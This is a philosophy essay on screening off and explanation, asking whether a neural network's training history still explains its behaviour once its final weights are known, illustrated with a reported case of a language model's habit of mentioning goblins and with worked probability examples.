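# Causes Screened Off by a Later State: Evidence, Explanation and the Training History of Neural Networks

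## What screening off is, and how final weights screen off training

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps. The network processes examples, a rule called the objective scores its outputs, and an algorithm called the optimizer changes the weights in a direction that should improve the score. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes its output from them and an input, such as a user's question. The training data are not used in this calculation. If the weights determine how a network responds to an input, does its training still explain anything?

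People who build networks talk as though it does. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the reward tended to favour outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Mentions also rose in nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI took as a sign that the habit had spread. The company reports no repeat run with only the reward removed, so its diagnosis rests on records. Still, most people would accept it as an explanation of why the model talked about goblins. Yet someone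 who had the model's weights and a user's prompt could calculate the probability that the next word is "goblin" without knowing about the reward, and learning about it afterwards would not change the result.

Three letters make the structure easier to see. Let H stand for the training history: the data, their order, the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices), the objective, and the checkpoints, or copies of the weights that developers save along the way. Let W stand for the final weights and B for the behaviour, meaning what the finished network does on given inputs. Training produces the weights and the weights produce the behaviour, which gives a causal chain:

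H → W → B

In this chain, W is the proximate (nearest) cause of the behaviour, and H is a distal (more remote) cause. Philosophers say that W screens off H from B.

### The definition

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose unfinished book *The Direction of Time* appeared posthumously in 1956. Reichenbach hoped to recover the order of causes and effects from probabilities alone. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C screens off A from E when P(E | A, C) = P(E | C). The vertical bar means "given", so the equation means that, given C, A makes no further difference to the probability of E.

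In 1971 Wesley Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation*, gave the definition that later debates about explanation mostly start from. It has an extra clause, and it refers to a reference class, which is the population in which one counts how often things happen. With trained networks as the reference class, and the letters above, it reads:

P(B | H, W) = P(B | W) ≠ P(B | H)

The equality on the left is Reichenbach's condition. The inequality on the right means that the history H and the weights W cannot each screen off the other. If H also screened off W, then P(B | H, W) would equal P(B | H). But it already equals P(B | W), so the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Salmon stresses this asymmetry, and it matters here because knowing the weights makes the history redundant for prediction, but the reverse is not true in general.

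On its own, the formula also covers factors that were never relevant. The colour of the cabinet that housed the computers satisfies it, because the colour makes no difference to behaviour with or without the weights. Salmon excludes such cases by applying the formula only to factors that are each statistically relevant, meaning that each changes the probability of the outcome when considered alone. In the full sense, then, W screens off H from B when H alone changes the probability of B but stops changing it once W is given. Salmon also held that a factor screened off in this way no longer has explanatory value.

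### Symptoms and earlier causes

Two different causal arrangements produce this pattern. In one, a common cause screens off a symptom. The standard example is the barometer. A fall in its mercury often comes before a storm and is a good predictor of one, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), if the pressure drops but a faulty barometer doesn't move, a storm is just as probable as it would have been with a working instrument.

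The other arrangement is a chain. Unprotected sex can cause AIDS, but only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have the virus, those who acquired it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who acquired it another way, so infection screens off the route of infection. Here, though, the screened-off factor is a real, though distal, cause of the outcome.

Reichenbach saw that a theory of causation must distinguish screening off by a common cause from screening off by an intermediate step, and he used time order to do it. On his account, an event is not a cause of a supposed effect if something earlier than the event, or simultaneous with it, screens it off from that effect. The pressure drop comes before the barometer reading, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. HIV infection comes after the exposure, so it does not rule out the exposure as a cause.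 Training likewise remains a cause of what a network does, because the weights that screen it off come later. The barometer reading does not explain the storm because it did not help produce it, and that reason for setting a cause aside does not apply to a network's training.

### A worked example

Invented numbers show how the pattern works. Suppose, unrealistically, that training comes in two kinds, h1 with a reward that favours creature words and h0 without it, and that it can end in only two sets of weights, w1 and w0. Let b be the event that the network mentions a goblin in reply to some fixed prompt. The two kinds of training are equally common, so P(h1) = 0.5. Training with the reward usually leads to w1, with P(w1 | h1) = 0.9, and training without it seldom does, with P(w1 | h0) = 0.2. A network with weights w1 mentions goblins with probability 0.8, and one with w0 with probability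 0.1. In a thousand networks one would then expect these counts:

| Training | Final weights | Networks | Networks that mention a goblin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | w1 | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| h1 | w0 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| h0 | w1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| h0 | w0 | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Training history alone helps predict whether a network mentions a goblin. Of the 500 networks trained with the reward, 365 mention one, so P(b | h1) = 0.73. Of the other 500, only 120 do, so P(b | h0) = 0.24. But among networks with the same weights, the share doesn't depend on training. It is 80% for networks with w1 and 10% for those with w0, whichever training they had. The difference between 0.73 and 0.24 arises entirely because the two kinds of training lead to w1 at different rates.

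That can be made exact. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, show that Reichenbach's algebra implies the following for any chain of this kind:

P(b | h1) − P(b | h0) = [P(w1 | h1) − P(w1 | h0)] × [P(b | w1) − P(b | w0)]

Here the left side is 0.73 − 0.24 = 0.49, and the right side is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Neither bracket can exceed 1, so the difference that history makes to behaviour is never larger than the difference that weights make. If training has little effect on which weights result, or the weights have little effect on the behaviour, the history will predict the behaviour poorly, even for someone who has no other evidence.

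### Independence in both directions

An investigator can also use the table to infer how a network was trained. Before any evidence, the probability of h1 is 0.5. If the investigator sees the network mention a goblin, the probability rises to 0.75, since 365 of the 485 networks that do so had the reward. Suppose the investigator instead starts by learning that the weights are w1. Of the 550 networks with those weights, 450 had the reward, so P(h1 | w1) = 0.82. If the investigator then runs the network and it mentions a goblin, the probability stays at 0.82, because 360 of the 440 networks that have w1 and mention a goblin had the reward. Once the investigator knows the weights, the behaviour provides no further evidence about the training.

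This holds whatever the numbers are. If H makes no difference to B given W, then the probability of both together, given W, is P(H | W) × P(B | W). Dividing that by P(B | W) gives the probability of H given both W and B, which is therefore P(H | W). Gábor Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, proves that the three ways of writing the condition are equivalent. One can always swap H with B in the condition, though not H with W, as Salmon pointed out.

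Reichenbach's account of chains has the same two-way character. He defined what it is for one event to lie causally between two others, and Clark Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, restates the definition in current notation. It consists of the screening-off equation and two strings of inequalities. In the goblin example they come out as follows:

1 > P(b | w1) > P(b | h1) > P(b) > 0, or 1 > 0.8 > 0.73 > 0.485 > 0

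1 > P(h1 | w1) > P(h1 | b) > P(h1) > 0, or 1 > 0.82 > 0.75 > 0.5 > 0

So w1 lies between h1 and b by Reichenbach's standard. But exchanging h1 and b turns each string into the other, so the definition would also be satisfied if the behaviour had come first and the training last.

The probabilities also cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause. If we relabel the thousand networks as a thousand days, and let w1 be a drop in air pressure, h1 a falling barometer and b a storm, every count in the table can stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a common cause with two effects and a chain of three events imply the same relations of statistical relevance. We can tell that the reward helped to produce the goblins, while the barometer did nothing to produce the storm, because we know how networks and barometers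 work.

Explanation, by contrast, seems to run in only one direction. The reward may explain why the network mentions goblins, but the mentions of goblins don't explain why OpenAI used the reward, even if they are good evidence that it did. Conditional independence is symmetric, so it can't account for this difference.

### What the later state must include

The equality P(B | H, W) = P(B | W) depends on the later state being complete, meaning that training can affect behaviour only through what that state includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this condition in its description of a chain, specifying that the early cause has no other route to the effect. A state can be incomplete because it leaves something out or because it is described too coarsely.

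Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate coarse description with the descendants of Queen Victoria. Her son Leopold had haemophilia, a blood-clotting disorder linked to a defective gene on the X chromosome. Leopold's daughter Alice was a carrier, with one defective copy of the gene and one sound copy, and her son Rupert had the disease. Given that Alice was a carrier, Rupert's chance of haemophilia was one half, whatever her father's condition. If we knew instead only that Alice was *not* a carrier, she could have two sound copies or two defective ones, and her father's condition would determine which. A father with haemophilia always passes the defective gene to a daughter, so she would have two defective copies and her son would certainly have the disease. If her father were healthy, she would have two sound copies and her son would not have it. Leopold's condition therefore still bears on Rupert's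 chance of haemophilia when Alice is described only as a carrier or not, but it adds nothing once the description distinguishes all three of her possible states.

The case also shows an ambiguity in Reichenbach's use of "screening off". As Glymour reads him, the term sometimes means independence given one particular value of the intermediate (Alice is a carrier) and sometimes independence given every value it could take. Final weights screen off training in the stronger, second sense, but only when W means the exact numbers. A summary or partial reading of the weights leaves out detail, as "carrier or not" does, so the training history may well add information.

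The complete state of a finished network in use consists of the weights W, the input, and any randomness used in choosing the output. W must include every number that the network carries over from training and uses to compute its output. For example, some networks contain a component called batch normalization, which keeps running averages of the signals that pass through it during training and later uses them to rescale new signals. The optimizer does not adjust these averages as it does ordinary weights, but they come from training and affect behaviour, so they belong in W.

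The input matters because people can put information about training into the prompt without it passing through the weights. When OpenAI's staff saw GPT-5.5 bring up goblins in the company's coding tool, they added an instruction to the standing prompt to restrain it. They were reacting to the model's output, so the influence of training still passed through the weights. If they had written the instruction after reading the training records, training would have affected the output by a second path, from the records to the prompt to the output. Counting the whole prompt as part of the input, including the part that users do not see, blocks that path.

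Randomness also affects the output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even with the draw switched off, commercial services do not reliably return the same answer twice. The main reason, given in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, is that the load on the servers varies, which changes the number of requests that a machine processes together. Weights, input and random draw therefore fix the output only if the computation runs in the same way each time. Screening off does not need certainty, and in the worked example w1 leads to a goblin only 80% of the time. It needs only that the remaining chance has nothing to do with how the network was trained.

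When the output is certain, the equality holds trivially, since no further information can change a probability of 1. Reichenbach put the "1 >" at the start of each string of inequalities to exclude such cases. Salmon's definition does not exclude them, so a network that runs without randomness can still count as a case of screening off.

The reason to believe the equality for real networks is that the program running the network works only from the weights, the input and the random draw, and does not read the training log. Nobody has established the equality by counting cases, as one might with storms. Two separate training runs of a large model will almost never end in exactly the same billions of numbers, so there is no population of networks with identical weights and different pasts to compare.

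All this concerns a network whose training is over. If training is going to continue, the weights are not enough. Vasileios Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, say that a training procedure has memory when the next change to the weights depends on more than the current weights and the current batch of examples. In their notation, where θ is the current weights, b the batch (not the behaviour of the earlier example), Δθ the next change and H the history up to that point, this means:

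P(Δθ | θ, b, H) ≠ P(Δθ | θ, b)

The optimizer is one source of such memory. Many optimizers use momentum, which means each step follows a running average of the directions computed at earlier steps, with older ones counting for less. A setting β controls how fast they fade. The influence of a step halves after log(0.5)/log(β) further steps, or about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and about 700 for β = 0.999. If two networks have identical weights and the momentum of one is reset to zero, they will still give the same answers to every question, but the next training step on the same examples can make their weights differ. The order of the data has a similar effect. If a program goes through a shuffled dataset once before repeating anything, the examples it uses next depend on which ones it has already used, and the weights don't list those.

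Sevetlidis and Pavlidis restore independence by enlarging the state to include, along with the weights, the optimizer's stored averages, the position in the data order, the state of the random-number generator and any other stored buffers. Given this larger state, the next update no longer depends on anything earlier. They grant that this is true "by construction", since one keeps adding to the state until the history makes no further difference. A file of final weights can therefore be enough to predict how a network will answer a prompt but not how another week of training would change it.

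## The case that a screened-off cause no longer explains

Screening off is a relation between probabilities, so a conclusion about explanation needs a further premise. Salmon supplied one in 1971, when he proposed that explaining an event means assembling the factors that are statistically relevant to it. Once those factors include a network's weights, its training makes no further difference to the probability of what it does, so training drops out of the explanation. On this view, OpenAI's reward for creature words explains the goblins in the model's output only if the weights are left out of the explanation.

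### Explanation as a set of relevant factors

Carl Hempel, whose theory of scientific explanation dominated the field at the time, held that an explanation is an argument from laws and facts which shows that the event was to be expected. Salmon objected that such an argument can have true premises and good logic and still explain nothing. In his example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does that avoids pregnancy, so we could have expected that Jones would not become pregnant. But men who take no pills don't become pregnant either. The pills make no difference to the outcome, and Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite factors that do.

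His statistical-relevance model builds an explanation out of such factors. It starts from a question of the form "Why does this x, which is an A, have the property B?" The question itself supplies the reference class, A. A property C is relevant to B within that class if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A)

and dividing the class into members with C and members without it is then a relevant partition. One keeps dividing until every subclass is homogeneous, which means that nobody could divide it further in a relevant way, even in principle, without already knowing which members have B. Subclasses with the same probability of B count as one, which keeps idle distinctions out. The finished explanation lists the subclasses, gives the probability of B in each, and says which of them x belongs to.

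In the worked example, 48.5% of the thousand invented networks mention a goblin. To explain why one of them does, we could divide the networks by training. This is a relevant partition, but neither group is homogeneous, because each contains some networks with w1 and some with w0. If we divide by weights instead, dividing further by training doesn't change the probabilities. Assuming that the remaining chance is irreducible, the complete explanation is that this network has w1, and that 80% of networks with w1 mention a goblin, compared with 10% of those with w0.

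Salmon also proposed a measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous. Each member is assigned the probability for its final subclass, and the measure is four times the variance of those probabilities, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The thousand networks score 0.49. When they are divided by training, those that had the reward score 0.18 and the rest 0.31, so about half of the variation remains. When they are divided by weights, both groups score 0. This fits Salmon's general claim that "causal proximity increases homogeneity".

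On this view, an explanation need not make the event likely. If a network with w0 mentions a goblin, its weights explain that too, although they lower the probability from 48.5% to 10%. Salmon accepted the same result for a coin biased towards tails that lands heads. Training is ruled out as an explanation only because it makes no difference to the probability once the weights are given.

### The screening-off rule

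Two factors can each divide a class in a relevant way, as training and weights do. Salmon's rule for such cases is that if one factor screens off the other, the screened-off factor "no longer has explanatory value". The rule was meant to deal with barometers and other symptoms, but his examples also include causes. He uses it to sort out three explanations of measles: the spots, which are a symptom; exposure to someone who has the disease, which is how the patient got it; and the presence of the virus.

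Salmon reasons the same way about paresis, a brain disease that sometimes develops years after infection with syphilis, and only in people whose latent syphilis has gone untreated. In the figures he quotes, 28 of 100 untreated people developed serious late complications, including paresis, and 72 had no late symptoms. He argues that latent syphilis still explains paresis, even though most people with it never develop the disease, because it divides the population in a relevant way. He adds in brackets that latent syphilis screens off primary and secondary syphilis, the earlier stages of the same infection. By the screening-off rule, those stages do not explain the paresis, even though the patient would never have had it without them. Salmon does not dwell on this, but the case has the same structure as a trained network, where the early infection corresponds to training and the latent infection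 to the weights.

The argument for accepting such a result is that nothing seems to be missing from the explanation. Someone who has a complete explanation knows which events to bet on, at what odds, and every factor that bears on the outcome. Salmon wrote, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" In his account, to explain an event is to provide the best grounds anyone could have had for predicting it. Training records would not improve the predictions of someone who had the weights and could compute with them. A defender of the rule can fairly ask what the records add to the explanation, even though they may be interesting as history.

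A defender of this view can also account for the feeling that OpenAI's diagnosis explains something. Salmon calls a class "practically homogeneous" when people know what would divide it further but find it too much trouble to do so. His example is a coin toss, whose result we could predict if we knew the starting conditions in enough detail. He also allows that a symptom can have real explanatory value as long as nobody knows that it is only a symptom. Nobody can identify a fondness for goblins by looking at a model's billions of weights. On this reading, the reward is a useful stand-in for facts about the weights that are too laborious to work out, and it would no longer count as an explanation once someone had worked them out.

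Dropping the rule also creates a problem, because Salmon relied on it to keep effects out of explanations. Suppose the two leading actors of a theatre company both fall ill after eating spoiled food, and the company cancels the performance. The cancellation is relevant to the illness because it makes it more probable that both actors are ill, but it doesn't explain why they are ill. To exclude it, Salmon imagined experiments in which someone decides independently whether the play goes on, for instance by keeping healthy substitutes ready. Under those conditions the spoiled meal screens off the cancellation, but not the other way round. A philosopher who drops the rule to keep training in the explanation needs another way to keep later events out.

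Salmon was less sure of this than the rule suggests. He wrote that he would have serious misgivings about his theory if causation could not be analysed in statistical terms, and he later gave up the idea that relevance relations explain anything by themselves.

### Action across a gap in time

The rule gets some support from the widely held view that the past affects the future only through the present. Hall and Paul (2013) state this view precisely in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*. If two possible worlds have the same laws, and the complete physical state of one at some moment is the same as that of the other at some moment, then the probabilities of all possible futures from those moments are also the same, whatever came before. Hall and Paul assume this for simplicity, without arguing for it, but most people would find it hard to deny. If it is true, a past event makes no further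 difference to the probabilities of future events once the complete present state is given. Jaegwon Kim raised a related worry about Fred Dretske's attempt to give an animal's learning history a role in explaining its movements.

Bertrand Russell took the alternative seriously in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Smelling peat smoke, for example, can remind someone of an earlier occasion when they smelled it. The usual account is that the first experience left a trace in the brain, and that the trace and the new smell together produce the memory. But nobody had observed the trace. Russell pointed out that the known facts fit a simpler kind of law, which he called "mnemic causation", in which past events and a present stimulus together cause the present response. On this view, the past experience is a proximate cause of the memory, with nothing in between to carry its influence.

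If mnemic causation were real, screening off would fail. Two people with identical brains and different pasts could respond differently to the same smell, so P(B | H, W) would not equal P(B | W), where W is now the state of the brain. Russell did not think this likely. His working hypothesis was that experience acts through changes in the body, but he thought the evidence for it incomplete. Brain damage can destroy memories, which shows that a suitable brain state is necessary for remembering, but not that it is sufficient. To show sufficiency, he wrote, one would need to see how an English speaker's brain differs from a French speaker's.

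Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, defends Russell against the most common objection, that a cause cannot act once it no longer exists. He still favors memory traces, because he thinks we need to posit them to make sense of certain features of memory.

For neural networks we have the evidence that Russell lacked. Developers copy weights to computers that took no part in training, and the copies behave as the original does. The calculation uses only the weights, the prompt and a random draw, and no step requires anything else. So we need not suppose that the past is also acting directly on the copies, though a follower of Russell could reply that it might be, since they share the original's past.

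So the premise about time holds for networks, but it implies only that training has no effect on behaviour except through the weights. Distal causes normally work through intermediate steps. A person who flips a switch affects the lamp only through the current in the wire, and we still cite the flip to explain why the light came on. To conclude that training explains nothing, a defender of the rule also needs Salmon's premise that to explain something is to list whatever still makes a difference to its probability.

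### Phenotypes and genes

Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, applied the rule to a dispute about evolution. Biologists disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, on organisms or on groups. Brandon noted that in ordinary selection among organisms, an organism's phenotype (its physical traits and behaviour) screens off its genotype (its genes) from its reproductive success:

P(success | phenotype, genotype) = P(success | phenotype) ≠ P(success | genotype)

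Suppose two plants carry the same genes for height, but one grows in poor soil and stays short. If tall plants attract more pollinators, the short one will set less seed despite its genes. A plant that is tall because of good soil will also set as much seed as one that is tall because of its genes. Brandon inferred that selection acts directly on phenotypes. He also held that explanations of why some organisms reproduce more than others should cite differences in phenotype, not genotype. Genes affect reproduction through traits, just as training affects behaviour through weights, so if Brandon was right about genes, one could make the same argument about training.

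Elliott Sober criticised this use of the rule in 1992. He is a pluralist about such chains. He holds that proximate and distal causes can both explain an effect, and that being closer to the effect doesn't make a cause the better explanation. *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection* (Brandon and colleagues, 1994) defended the approach against three of Sober's criticisms.

A different objection is that the example cannot show what Brandon wanted it to show. This seems to me decisive against using the test on levels.

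McClamrock (1995), in *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection*, illustrates screening off with a car. Pressing the pedal opens the throttle, and the throttle controls the engine's speed. If we hold the throttle fixed, the pedal no longer affects the speed. The same happens in any causal chain, and it shows only that the throttle comes later than the pedal. Traits develop from genes, so they would screen off genes from reproductive success simply because they are closer to it in the causal chain.

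McClamrock argues that to learn about levels, we should compare two descriptions of the same thing at the same time. The throttle is a device that regulates the flow of air, and it is also, say, an aluminium butterfly valve. If we fix how it regulates the air, it makes no difference to the engine whether the valve is aluminium or plastic. This screening off cannot be due to proximity, because neither description refers to an earlier event. Training, by contrast, comes before the weights it produces, so the weights may screen it off only because they come later.

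In 1997 Christopher Hitchcock questioned whether the fact that phenotype screens off genotype gives any support to the claim that explanations should cite phenotypes. Brandon's *Discussion: Reply to Hitchcock* (1997) maintains that Hitchcock's two counterexamples fail. Even if they do, the inference from screening off to explanation still needs a reason behind it. Salmon had one, since he equated explaining an event with giving the best grounds for predicting it. The facts about genes and traits give a reader who doubts that equation no other reason to accept the inference, so the biological case is an application of the rule and not independent evidence for it.

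### A regress

The rule also excludes too many causes. Salmon says that in the process leading up to an event, later stages screen off earlier ones, right up to the event itself. So if latent syphilis replaces primary syphilis as the explanation of paresis, it must be replaced in turn. The condition of the infected brain a year before the first symptoms of paresis screens off the latent infection, the condition a month before screens off that one, and so on.

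If time is dense, so that there is always another moment between any two, the series has no last member. Bernecker notes that continuous time leaves an interval between any cause and effect that are not simultaneous. Some later stage of the process will fall within that interval, so by the rule no cause that precedes the effect explains it. Events after the effect cannot explain it either, since its causes screen them off. It follows that nothing explains anything, and Salmon's own explanation of paresis fails too.

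A computer works in discrete steps, so for networks the series does end, but it ends after the weights. A language model uses its weights to compute probabilities for the next word. Suppose that a network with weights w1 gives "goblin" a probability of 0.8 on half of the prompts it receives and 0 on the other half. From the weights alone, we should expect the word 40% of the time. If we know that the computed probability is 0.8, we should expect it 80% of the time whether or not we also know the weights, so the computed probability screens off the weights. The program then picks a word at random and stores it before displaying it, and the stored word screens off everything before it. Under the rule, the network mentioned a goblin because the word "goblin" was stored for display, which predicts the output perfectly but explains almost nothing.

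The regress has an exception, but it doesn't help the case against training. Salmon's definition requires that P(B | W) differ from P(B | H), and a complete enough history can make them equal. If training with the reward in the worked example always led to w1, and training without it always led to w0, the reward would predict goblins with a probability of 0.8, exactly as w1 does, and neither would screen off the other in Salmon's sense. Hall and Paul, who assume deterministic laws, say more generally that later causes make earlier ones redundant "and vice versa". If a computer could repeat a training run exactly, a full record of the run would determine the final weights, so the rule would give no reason to prefer the weights to the record.

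Under the rule, whether the reward explains the goblins at all depends on a small element of chance in training, which seems irrelevant. A reward that leads to w1 nine times out of ten has no explanatory value once we know the weights, but it would keep its value if it led to w1 every time.

### Down to the physics

The demand for homogeneous classes also pushes explanations towards ever finer physical detail. Salmon hoped to capture the explanations that people give for practical purposes. Meixner argues in *Homogeneity and Explanatory Depth* that homogeneity and screening off work against that aim, and that under Salmon's model only explanations in the most basic physical terms are satisfactory.

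This could happen to the weights. Suppose a faulty memory chip occasionally changes a digit while a network is running. The machine's exact physical state then includes something that affects the output but is missing from the weights the developers saved. Given that physical state, the saved weights make no further difference to the output. They are relevant but screened off, so by the rule they lose their explanatory value, just as training did. Anyone who uses the rule to drop training from the explanation must therefore be ready to drop the weights too, in favor of a description of electric charges.

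McClamrock's throttle suggests a partial answer. When the hardware works properly, fixing the weights makes the brand of chip irrelevant to the output, so the higher-level description can screen off some of the physical detail. Salmon's preference for the broadest homogeneous class supports the same answer, because it rules out dividing a class when the division makes no difference. But this works only if the physical detail makes no difference, and in most everyday explanations it makes some. A spoiled meal explains why two actors fell ill, though how ill they became will also have depended on many facts about their bodies. One could instead reject the idea that physics always explains best. *Explanatory Depth* (Weslake 2010) defends an account on which explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics.

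### What a defender can restrict

One way to stop the regress is to apply the rule only to factors that exist at the same time. Hall and Paul add a similar restriction when they consider the proposal that an event's causes are a set of earlier events that together suffice for it, with none redundant. Since causes at different times make one another redundant, they require the events in the set to be simultaneous. With the same restriction, the screening-off rule would still apply to the choice between a throttle's function and its material, but no longer to training and weights.

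Restricting the rule to symptoms has the same effect. The rule would still exclude the barometer, and it would keep every genuine cause, including primary syphilis and the reward for creature words. Most people probably want this from the rule, but it requires an independent way to tell causes from symptoms, which Salmon had hoped to do without.

A defender who wants to keep the conclusion about training could fix a list of variables in advance. If the list contains only training, weights and behaviour, the weights screen off training, nothing on the list screens off the weights, and the regress never starts. But if we add the computed probabilities to the list, they screen off the weights. Whether the weights explain the goblins would then depend on which variables somebody had chosen to list, and the defender would have to justify stopping at the weights. There may be good practical reasons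 to stop there, since developers can store, copy and edit weights, but those reasons are unrelated to screening off.

The most defensible version of the argument concludes only that the training history adds nothing for someone who already has the weights and the prompt and wants to know how probable a given reply was. This follows from the equality P(B | H, W) = P(B | W). Neither the regress nor the objection from physics applies, because this version allows many stages of a process to be sufficient for the same prediction. But it shows only that the history is redundant for prediction. A second map of a city is redundant for a driver who has a good one, but it is no less accurate. To show that training has no explanatory value, one would also have to show that better prediction is all we want from an explanation.

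## The case that explanation follows the whole causal history

Salmon changed his mind about what an explanation is within a few years of proposing the screening-off rule. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) wrote that he no longer took a set of statistically relevant factors to be a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". He now thought an explanation must also describe causes. Training is a cause of what a network does, so it arguably belongs in the explanation even if the weights make it redundant for prediction.

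### What a perfect predictor would lack

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. If the world is deterministic, the demon can work out every earlier and later event. Salmon asked whether the demon's scientific knowledge would still lack anything. It would not if explaining an event only meant showing that the event was to be expected.

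Salmon thought Laplace's demon might lack a good deal, mainly because explanation runs from earlier to later and inference need not. The demon can infer yesterday's events from today's as easily as it can infer tomorrow's, but today's events don't explain yesterday's. People can infer the past more easily than the future, because the past leaves records and the future doesn't. From a newspaper report we can learn details of a car accident that nobody could have predicted an hour earlier, but the report neither caused the accident nor explains it. Salmon traced the direction of explanation to causation, since causes come before their effects.

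He can therefore exclude later events from explanations without using the screening-off rule. The cancelled performance doesn't explain why the two actors fell ill, because it came afterwards and didn't cause their illness. Similarly, we explain a blackout by the power failure that caused it rather than by the looting that followed.

People can also predict something without understanding it. Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the moon, but they did not understand why until he showed that gravity links the two. Salmon held that explanation provides "knowledge of the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world".

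Someone with a network's weights and a powerful enough computer is a little like the demon. They can calculate how probable any reply is, but if Salmon is right, they may still be unable to explain it. The knowledge they lack might be about how the weights turn a prompt into a reply, which is also a mechanism, rather than about training. Salmon's argument extends to training only with the further claim that causes count toward an explanation however far back they lie.

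### Why only earlier events disqualify a cause

The philosopher Patrick Suppes also includes Reichenbach's time restriction, which lets a remote cause remain a cause, in his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*.

Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* sets out Suppes's names for these cases. An event is a *prima facie* cause of a later event if it raises that event's probability. It is a spurious cause if events before it screen it off, as with the falling barometer, and an indirect cause if events in between screen it off. The same kind of equation can therefore identify either a spurious cause or an indirect one, depending on when the screening event happens.

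The timing matters because a common cause has to act before its effects, so anything that produces both the barometer's fall and the storm must come before the barometer falls. When a cause works through a later event, we should expect that event to screen it off. If being screened off by a later event disqualified a cause, even the drop in air pressure would not cause the storm, because it acts through later states of the atmosphere.

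Suppes had a second motive, which can count against the weights. Suppose half of all training runs use a reward for creature words and end in weights w1 or w2 with equal probability. The other runs end in w1 a quarter of the time, w2 a quarter of the time, and w0 otherwise. Networks with w1 or w2 mention goblins half the time, and networks with w0 never do. On its own, w1 raises the probability of a goblin mention to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for networks with other weights. But if we know that the run used the reward, w1 makes no difference, because the only alternative is w2, which leads to goblin mentions equally often.

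In a case like this, Suppes held that w1 is not a cause of the word "goblin", since the reward had already fixed the word's probability. The earlier link in the chain disqualifies the later one, which reverses Salmon's rule. That seems too strict, since the program did use w1 to produce the word. Still, it shows that what we count as a cause depends heavily on which of two events we allow to screen off the other.

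### Links in a chain

Reichenbach's definition of causal betweenness requires both the screening-off equation and a rise in the probability of the outcome from one link to the next. Salmon's 1971 rule treats the equation as a reason to drop the reward from the explanation, but in Reichenbach's definition it helps identify the reward as the first link in a causal chain.

The definition works for typical cases but fails when a step toward the result made that result less likely. Salmon discusses an example by Deborah Rosen in which a golfer's ball hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a good score less likely, so the definition excludes it from the chain, although the ball went in only because it hit the branch. Craps is a more ordinary example. A player has slightly less than an even chance of winning before the first throw, and a one-in-three chance after throwing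 a 4. If she goes on to win, the 4 was still part of the chain that led to the win.

The worked example contains such networks too. Fifty networks had the reward but ended up with w0, and five of them still mention a goblin. The probability of a goblin is 0.1 given w0 and 0.73 given the reward, so w0 does not lie between the reward and the goblin by Reichenbach's definition. Yet any influence that training had on those five replies passed through w0. w0 still satisfies the screening-off equation and fails only the requirement that each link raise the probability.

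Some spurious causes also escape the test. Salmon imagines a novice at pool who tries a shot that, if it sinks the 8-ball, will almost inevitably sink the cue ball too. The novice has an even chance of success, and the 8-ball falls first. The probability that the cue ball falls in is 1/2 given only that the novice tries the shot, but about 1 once the 8-ball has dropped. The attempt is the common cause of both falls, but it does not screen off one from the other, so the fall of the 8-ball looks like a cause of the fall of the cue ball. The exact motion of both balls just after they collide would screen it off, but Salmon thought it artificial to include that. He thought the problem was that these theories try to build causation out of probabilities between separate events and leave out the physical connections between them.

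### Processes and interactions

Salmon's replacement starts from causal processes, which can carry a mark. A moving car is a causal process because, if it scrapes a wall, the scratch stays on it as it drives on. The car's moving shadow is not, because if it bends as it passes over the wall, it returns to its old shape on the other side. Two processes interact causally when they meet and each leaves a lasting change in the other, as in a collision.

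Salmon's main illustration is a group of soldiers who watched an American atomic test, code-named Smokey, at close range in 1957. Eight of the 2,235 soldiers were reported to have leukaemia, a rate well under 1% but higher than normal. To explain one soldier's illness, Salmon first collects the facts that change its probability, such as the soldier's distance from the explosion. Then he explains why those facts matter: radiation travelled from the bomb to the soldier's body and damaged cells there. A full description of those cells a year later would presumably make the distance redundant for predicting the disease, but Salmon still explains the disease by the blast.

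By 1984, in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon was calling explanation a "two-tiered affair". Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, takes the book to mean that statistics now serve only as evidence for causal claims, and that the causal claims do the explaining. OpenAI's figures on goblins and rewards would belong to the first tier. The second tier would be an account of how the reward changed the weights, and how computers stored those weights and used them to produce text. The fact that the weights screen off the training is also statistical, and the causal chain from training to weights to behaviour explains it.

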